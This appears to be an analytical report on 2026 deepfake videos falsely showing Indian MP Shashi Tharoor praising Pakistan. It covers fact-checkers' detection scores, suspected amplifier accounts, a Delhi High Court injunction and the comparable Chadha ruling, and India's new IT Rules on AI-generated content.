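In October, Mathrubhumi examined a photograph that seemed to show Tharoor sitting with Neha Bora, a leader of the All India Students Association. *Digitally altered photo of Shashi Tharoor and Neha Bora* (2026) does not describe the photograph as AI-generated. The image was manipulated, but this may have been the kind of ordinary retouching that Tharoor complained about in 2019.

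### What the detection scores establish

Fact-checkers often quote scores from two tools. Hiya's detector rates a voice's authenticity from 0 to 100, so a low score suggests a fake. Hive's estimates the likelihood that AI generated the speech, so a high score suggests a fake. Geo Fact Check's *Fact-check* (2026) reports the Hiya score for the 8 April video.

| Video | Hiya: authenticity out of 100 | Hive: likelihood of AI speech |
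|---|---|---|
| Cricket, February | 2 (Alphonso) | not reported |
| Iran war, March | 20, 31 and 5 for three phrases (Soch Fact Check) | not reported |
| Ceasefire, 8 April | 37 (Geo Fact Check) | 51% (The Express Tribune) |
| "Colonisation", April | 2 (The Quint) | 98.3% (The Quint) |
| Thai chamber talk, undated | 3 (The Quint) | 99.3% (The Quint) |
| Mecca pact, August | not reported | 98.7% (Soch Fact Check), 91% (iVerify Pakistan) |

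The two scores for the "colonisation" video are strong evidence of a synthetic voice. The chance that the whole video is fake also depends on how common fakes are among the clips tested, so it isn't simply 98.3%. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips. If one clip in 20 is fake, for every 1,000 clips it will flag about 48 fakes and 48 genuine ones, so a flag will be right only half the time. Fact-checkers mostly test clips they already suspect, so their results should be more reliable. But a voter who runs every political video through a detector would get many false alarms.

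The 8 April video shows the opposite problem, since Hive's score of 51% was barely above chance although the video was undoubtedly fake. Alt News found the segment of the December interview in which Sardesai makes the same hand movements while asking about Bangladesh. A December interview could not have included a comment on an April ceasefire. The date of the NDTV interview likewise shows that the August video is fake.

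Tools that examine images did worse at detecting the fakes than those that examine audio. Soch Fact Check sent the March and August videos to a Northwestern University system that runs 22 detection models on the images and 70 on the audio. For the March video, 64 of the audio models put the probability of a fake above 0.5, but only two of the image models did. For the August video, 61 audio models and seven image models did, and a separate detector from the chipmaker NVIDIA rated the video as real. Soch Fact Check wrote that "all" the models had found both videos likely to be fake, which is wrong, since a probability below 0.5 means that a model rated the video as more likely real than fake.

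The low image scores make sense if most of the picture was genuine. In the March video, the Northwestern system's human analysts saw teeth that changed shape and a neck that passed through a shirt collar. Audio engineer Shaur Azher compared the sound with PTI's original and noticed that the fake lacked natural breaths and had a suspiciously even hum of traffic. In the August video, the poor picture quality hid most of the visual clues.

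Finding the original video is much better evidence than any detector's score, and all the detailed fact checks of Tharoor videos relied on it. This method works only if someone has published the original. A fabricated phone call has no original, so checkers would have to rely on detectors, witnesses and circumstantial evidence.

### Who made them?

Nobody has publicly identified who made any of these videos. @InsiderWB posted the February, March and 8 April fakes, but that doesn't prove its owner made them. Alt News called the accounts that spread the 8 April video pro-Pakistan, and BOOM used the same term for @InsiderWB. The Quint's *How Pakistan-Linked Accounts Are Running a Disinformation Campaign Against India* said @InsiderWB did not reveal its location. NewsMeter's *Pakistan-linked social media handles target Indian institutions with warfare propaganda in 2025* listed the account as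 based in the United States, with signs of a link to Pakistan.

*How AI-Driven Deepfakes Are Fueling Disinformation Against India On X* (Rebelo, Alphonso and Chowdhury, 2025) identifies @InsiderWB as one of the main sources of a coordinated campaign. Its accounts posted at the same time and quickly amplified one another, and some posed as Indians while X gave their location as Pakistan. The three reporters thought it looked like the work of a troll farm but wrote that it was "not clear who is behind this campaign". Pakistani officials helped to spread two of the Tharoor videos, but this does not show that the Pakistani state produced any. Several of the most thorough debunkings also came from Pakistan.

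Tharoor was one of many targets. *How Pro-Pak X Handles Used AI-Driven Deepfakes To Exploit CJP Protests* (Alphonso, 2026) reports at least 20 deepfakes from the same network about a single protest movement in Delhi. Their subjects included Modi and Nishikant Dubey, the BJP member who had tried to remove Tharoor as committee chair in 2020. Most of these videos attacked a BJP government, and there is no evidence that the BJP's IT cell, which Tharoor had blamed for earlier falsehoods, was involved.

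X withheld @InsiderWB in India after legal demands. This did not stop other accounts from reposting its videos.

### Tharoor's rule for spotting fakes

On 31 March 2026, Tharoor advised people to disbelieve anything he had not tweeted. On 9 April, he wrote that a statement was fake if it appeared neither on his own timeline nor on that of the supposed interviewer or media source. He also said he was disappointed that so many people believed the videos and attacked him for views he had not expressed.

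The wider April rule is a big improvement. On the day Tharoor posted it, he told NDTV, "What the Pakistanis are doing is working for peace that we also want", and added that India should be celebrating this. The remark was genuine, but close enough to the fakes that a wary viewer might have dismissed it. Under the March rule, it would have counted as false unless Tharoor had posted it himself, whereas NDTV's own post was enough to confirm it under the April rule. The fact-checkers did roughly the same check, looking for the interview on the broadcaster's account, which would have exposed the cricket video within minutes.

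Neither version helps when a real video comes with a false date. In May 2025, Tharoor was leading a diplomatic delegation abroad after India's military operation against Pakistan. People shared a clip of him disparaging Donald Trump's statesmanship and intellect, and claimed he had just said it on American soil. Das (2025), in *Video Of Shashi Tharoor Criticising Donald Trump Is From 2024*, found that the clip came from a literature festival in New York in September 2024, before Trump won the election. Tharoor had posted a longer version that month, so the clip passes both of his tests. The festival's Instagram account had reposted the excerpt on 23 May 2025, which would have made it look recent.

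The rule also fails for genuine remarks that nobody involved wants to publish, such as those in a leaked recording or a speech filmed by an audience member. It can also fail for a broadcast interview that is later taken down. In 2024 an election official ordered 24 News to stop showing the interview in which Tharoor had talked about vote-buying. If the channel also removed its online copies, that interview would now count as fake under his rule.

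The rule invites the liar's dividend, because it lets a politician and a friendly outlet have an awkward statement treated as fake by not posting it. P. Thiagarajan, the Tamil Nadu minister who blamed AI for two damaging recordings in 2023, could have used it to dismiss the one that experts found authentic. Tharoor does not seem to have abused the rule, since fact-checkers confirmed his denials by finding the original footage. But voters can't assume the same of every politician who adopts it. They would do better to look for the full recording, check its date, and treat a statement with no traceable source as unverified.

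## The Delhi High Court order and India's rules on AI-generated content

By April 2026 Tharoor had denied the fakes on X and fact-checkers had traced several to their original footage, but copies kept appearing. On 2 April he wrote to the central government and the Delhi police commissioner, asking them to act. In early May he sued in the Delhi High Court. On 8 May Justice Mini Pushkarna granted him an interim injunction, an order that restrains conduct until the court decides the case. Its wording is broad enough to cover political satire as well as deception. Less than two months later, another judge of the same court refused an almost identical request.

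### The suit

According to the Delhi High Court's order in *Shashi Tharoor versus Ashok Kumar & Ors* (2026), Tharoor sued X, Instagram's owner Meta, two central government authorities and "Ashok Kumar", a name Indian courts use, like John Doe, for people the plaintiff cannot identify. Here it refers to whoever made and uploaded the videos.

Tharoor said these people had cloned his face, voice, vocabulary and mannerisms to make him praise Pakistan's diplomacy. According to the suit, the fakes had fooled members of the public, the political establishment and foreign journalists, and damaged his credibility. He chairs parliament's committee on external affairs, so a remark about diplomacy in his voice carries more weight than one from most MPs. His senior advocate, Amit Sibal, told the court that the videos also affected India's standing and that foreign states could misuse them, according to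 News Arena India's *Tharoor moves HC over his AI deepfake videos* (2026).

The harm to Tharoor is much easier to establish than the harm to India. Supporters had contacted him in distress about things he had never said. Pakistani officials had shared two of the videos, but the order contains no example of a government relying on one.

He also called the videos a deliberate attempt to interfere with the Kerala state election, for which he was campaigning in March and early April. The timing is weak evidence for this. The cricket video appeared in February, before the period he described, and similar fakes were still appearing in August and September. The fakes were also about Pakistan and Modi's foreign policy, not Kerala. They could still have lost his party votes, but that would not show that the forgers meant to influence the election.

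Tharoor sued for a permanent injunction. He relied mainly on personality rights, a person's right to control the use of their name, face, voice and other recognisable traits. He also alleged breach of privacy, identity theft, forgery and passing off (misrepresenting something as another person's).

### What the judge ordered

Lawyers for Meta and the government attended the hearing, but the order records none for X. An Indian court can grant an interim injunction if the plaintiff has an arguable case, the balance of convenience favours them, and they would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. Pushkarna found that Tharoor met all three conditions. She wrote that he had "exclusive control" over the use of his personality, basing this on Articles 19 and 21 of the constitution, which protect free speech and personal liberty. She did not discuss the free speech of people who might want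 to imitate or mock him in her reasons.

The main ban applies to the unknown defendants and anyone acting through them. They may not use Tharoor's name, likeness, voice, "signature oratorical cadence" or "highly refined vocabulary" to make or share deepfakes, cloned audio or altered videos for any "commercial, political, or malicious purpose". The ban covers only synthetic or altered media, so it does not stop anyone from writing like Tharoor.

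The word "political" is a bigger problem. The three purposes are alternatives, so the ban covers a video with a political purpose even if it is not malicious and deceives nobody. The ban has no exception for parody or for videos clearly labelled as AI. It also extends to "any other technology", so forgers could not escape it by using ordinary editing software.

Pushkarna told X to take down one link immediately. She told Meta to keep blocking the Instagram links listed in the suit, which it had blocked that morning. These links were a small part of what was online, since the 8 April video alone had copies on several accounts.

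Sibal had shown the court three links to the same video and had said that copies returned under new addresses after complaints under the IT Rules, according to The News Minute's *Delhi HC to pass interim order on Shashi Tharoor's plea*. The order therefore lets Tharoor report further fakes directly to the platforms' lawyers if the content is similar to the videos in the suit. A platform with doubts must tell him, and he can then return to the judge.

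This saves him from filing a new application for every copy, which seems sensible when the copies are identical. It works less well for a new video that might be satire, because the platform makes the first decision and the uploader has no part in the process. The order sets no deadline for these later removals. It also refers to lawyers "who have entered appearance", but X had no lawyer at the hearing.

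X and Meta had three weeks to give Tharoor the names, phone numbers, email addresses and login records of the people behind the listed links. This could have been the most useful part of the order, because the forgers were still unidentified. But platforms have only the details that account holders gave them and records of where they logged in. Someone who shared a fake in good faith would also have their details given to a politician before any court had heard from them.

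A court official was to hold a procedural hearing on 13 July, and the directions were to last until the next hearing before a judge on 13 October. It is unclear what happened on either date, whether the judge extended the order, or whether the platforms supplied the details. The order did not stop the forgers, as the fake about the Mecca defence pact spread on X in August.

### Personality rights for a sitting MP

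Most people who had won similar orders were entertainers. ThePrint's *HC protects MP Shashi Tharoor's personality rights, directs removal of deepfake video* (2026) lists the actors Aishwarya Rai Bachchan and Salman Khan, the podcaster Raj Shamani and the cricketer Gautam Gambhir, among others. Another politician, Pawan Kalyan, the deputy chief minister of Andhra Pradesh, had obtained protection before Tharoor.

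In a typical commercial case, a business uses an actor's face to sell something without permission, and the actor loses a fee or seems to endorse a product. Tharoor complained instead that the videos gave him opinions he didn't hold, and nobody was using his face to sell anything. An MP also has a weaker claim than an actor to control his image, because voters and opponents need to quote, depict and ridicule the people who govern them.

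Still, there is a good argument for giving politicians some protection of this kind. A defamation plaintiff has to show that a false statement damaged their reputation. A fake in which a candidate backs a popular policy might not do that, but it would still deceive voters about the candidate's position. A right over one's voice and face covers fakes whether or not they damage a reputation. It is also fast. Tharoor got his order within a week of going to court, and Meta had blocked the listed links before the judge ruled.

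The clearest argument against a broad right is in the Delhi High Court's decision in *Raghav Chadha versus Ashok Kumar John Doe and Ors*, dated 1 July 2026. After Chadha, a member of parliament's upper house, left the Aam Aadmi Party for the BJP, he complained of a wave of AI-generated videos and images attacking him. He sought a ban in nearly the same words as Tharoor's order, including the phrase "highly refined vocabulary".

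Justice Subramonium Prasad did not think the suit concerned personality rights. In his view, a plaintiff must show that the unauthorised use of their identity would confuse people into thinking the plaintiff had endorsed something. When he asked whether Chadha was pressing the personality rights claim, Chadha's lawyer dropped it and relied on defamation alone.

That made the test much harder. Prasad cited *Bloomberg v. Zee*, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court warned judges not to block publication before trial, especially without hearing the other side, unless the material is malicious or "palpably false". He also cited older rulings that public figures must not be too "thin-skinned". He ordered the removal of six of the 52 items before him, which he found profane and vulgar, and required the platforms to disclose account details only for those six. He held that the rest was mostly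 satire about Chadha's political decisions. Scroll.in's *Can politicians be so sensitive?* (2026) put the number of removed posts at five, but the judgment lists six.

The two rulings differ partly because the facts differed. Viewers took the Tharoor videos for real interviews, and the original footage showed that the words were false. Most of the Chadha items were jokes about something he had really done. Tharoor might well have won removal of his videos under Prasad's approach too, because they caused confusion and seemed to show him endorsing another country's diplomacy. But Prasad's reasoning would not support a ban on all synthetic media of an MP made for a political purpose.

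A narrower order, banning only media that present invented remarks as genuine, would have covered the fakes described in Tharoor's suit and left obvious parody alone. Tharoor's own party, Congress, would benefit from that distinction. If Modi had an order like Tharoor's and a court enforced it literally, the party's 2024 parody of Modi as a singer would be unlawful.

Judges on the court have not settled the question. In July 2026 Justice Jyoti Singh heard a suit by the cricketer Abhishek Sharma, partly over an AI-altered image of him with his manager. She said the line between defamation and personality rights was thin and "in a flux", according to ANI's *Delhi HC on Abhishek Sharma's Personality Rights Suit* (2026). Meta's lawyer warned that treating all adverse content as a breach of personality rights could force platforms to "clean up the internet". Later that year the court ordered the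 removal of AI-generated videos and posts about Delhi's chief minister, Rekha Gupta. WebIndia123's *Delhi HC orders removal of AI-generated videos targeting Rekha Gupta* (2026) reports that the court held that political satire could not be allowed to harm a person's dignity irreparably. A politician's chances may therefore depend heavily on which judge hears the case.

They also depend on money. The order lists nine lawyers for Tharoor, led by a senior advocate, and Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court protects Shashi Tharoor's personality rights, blocks deepfakes praising Pakistan* identifies their firm as Trilegal. A village council candidate whose voice someone had cloned would probably have to rely on the platforms' complaint forms and the police, both of which Tharoor had tried without lasting success before he sued.

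### The new IT Rules

The government began working on general rules for AI-generated content before the fakes of Tharoor appeared. On 22 October 2025 the IT ministry published draft amendments to the IT Rules and gave the public until 6 November to comment, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *Proposed Rules for AI Generated Content Amid Deepfake Concerns*. The draft introduced the term "synthetically generated information" and proposed a label covering at least 10% of an image or video, according to Courtbook's *India's New IT Rules 2025 to Mandate Clear Labels on AI-Generated Content*.

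Under the text published by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY, 2025), large platforms would have to ask users whether their uploads were synthetic and use "reasonable and proportionate technical measures" to check the answers. A platform that knowingly allowed unlabelled synthetic material would be treated as failing in its duty of care, which would put its safe harbour at risk.

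The ministry issued the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect on 20 February, according to Chambers' *Government Notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026*. They kept the duty to collect and check users' declarations. According to SCC Online, labels must now be clear and noticeable, audio must include a spoken disclosure, and files must carry permanent metadata about their origin where technically feasible. Platforms must not let users remove any of these.

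Outlook Business' *Meity Notifies IT Rules to Curb Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* summarises the definition as covering material "artificially or algorithmically created or modified" so that it looks real. That wording might also cover ordinary edits that mislead, such as the 2024 video of Amit Shah.

The biggest change cut the time platforms have to remove content after a court or government order from 36 hours to three, according to ThePrint's *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs*. Supreme Court Observer's *Tick, tock, takedown* reports that the limit for removing intimate images shared without consent fell from 24 hours to two, and the limit for dealing with users' complaints fell from 15 days to seven. Outlook India's *AI, Anonymity and Accountability* says the two-hour limit also covers impersonation. If so, it would apply to the videos of Tharoor.

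These rules were already in force when the March and April fakes of Tharoor spread on X, but did little to stop them. People who forge an interview are unlikely to declare it, so labelling depends on the platform's detection, and commercial detectors had struggled with the 8 April video. The three-hour limit starts only when the platform receives an order, and someone has to find each new copy before anyone can order its removal. The rules may work better for honest users, such as parties that send voters authorised messages in a cloned voice.

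Critics worried more that platforms would delete lawful posts. According to a critique in ThePrint, the shorter deadline applies to all illegal content, synthetic or not, and was not in the draft the public commented on. DW noted that officials can order removals under any Indian law, including those on national security and public order. Three hours leaves a platform little time to question an order. It may lose its safe harbour if it leaves up an unlawful post, and it risks much less by deleting a lawful one.

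The critique in ThePrint cites studies in which 99.7% of the deleted comments examined on Facebook and 98.9% on YouTube were lawful, and concludes that fear of liability drives removals. The figures alone can't show this, because platforms also delete plenty of lawful spam and abuse under their own policies and might have removed many of those comments without any legal pressure. Liability does give platforms an incentive to remove too much, but the size of that incentive in India is unknown.

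The government soon proposed to go further with a second set of draft amendments, under which ordinary users who comment on news and current affairs could be treated like registered news publishers. Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) called for the amendments to be withdrawn and warned that people would censor themselves.

### What Tharoor has said about AI policy

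Tharoor's best-documented remarks on AI policy in 2026 were about the AI Impact Summit, an international meeting in New Delhi in February. Rahul Gandhi had called it a "disorganised PR spectacle", and Congress president Mallikarjun Kharge had also criticised it. A day after Gandhi's post, Tharoor told reporters that the opening days had gone "extremely well" despite "some glitches", according to Onmanorama. He had not yet attended, but was due to speak the next day. He praised the visiting leaders for wanting AI development to focus on its impact on society, and said India had "clearly led the drive in this area".

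Tharoor was willing to contradict his party's leaders. But his reported remarks don't mention deepfakes or the duties of platforms, even though he had denounced the cricket video a week earlier and the new IT Rules were about to take effect. His view of those rules, including the three-hour deadline, is unclear.

At the same event he criticised *The Kerala Story*, a film about religious conversions in his state, as "hate-mongering". He said there had been about 30 such cases over several years, not the thousands claimed in the film. In the reported remarks, he objected to turning a few cases into propaganda but did not call for a ban.

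His lawsuit is therefore the best evidence of what he wants done about deepfakes. The reported pleadings concern his own likeness and do not propose a general law. He named the government as a defendant, but none of the judge's five directions requires it to do anything.

Tharoor used the complaints process under the IT Rules seven years after attacking the draft version, but the two actions may be consistent. He had objected to officials having power over offensive posts. A complaint about fabricated speech is much narrower than that, and he also took his case to a judge.

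The ban on synthetic media made for any political purpose is harder to reconcile with his 2018 warning that regulation could lead to censorship. The order does not reproduce his request word for word, so the ban's wording may have come from his lawyers or from the judge. Either way, he could ask the court to limit the ban to media that present invented words or actions as real. The narrower ban would still protect him against fakes like the cricket video and would let his opponents make fun of him.
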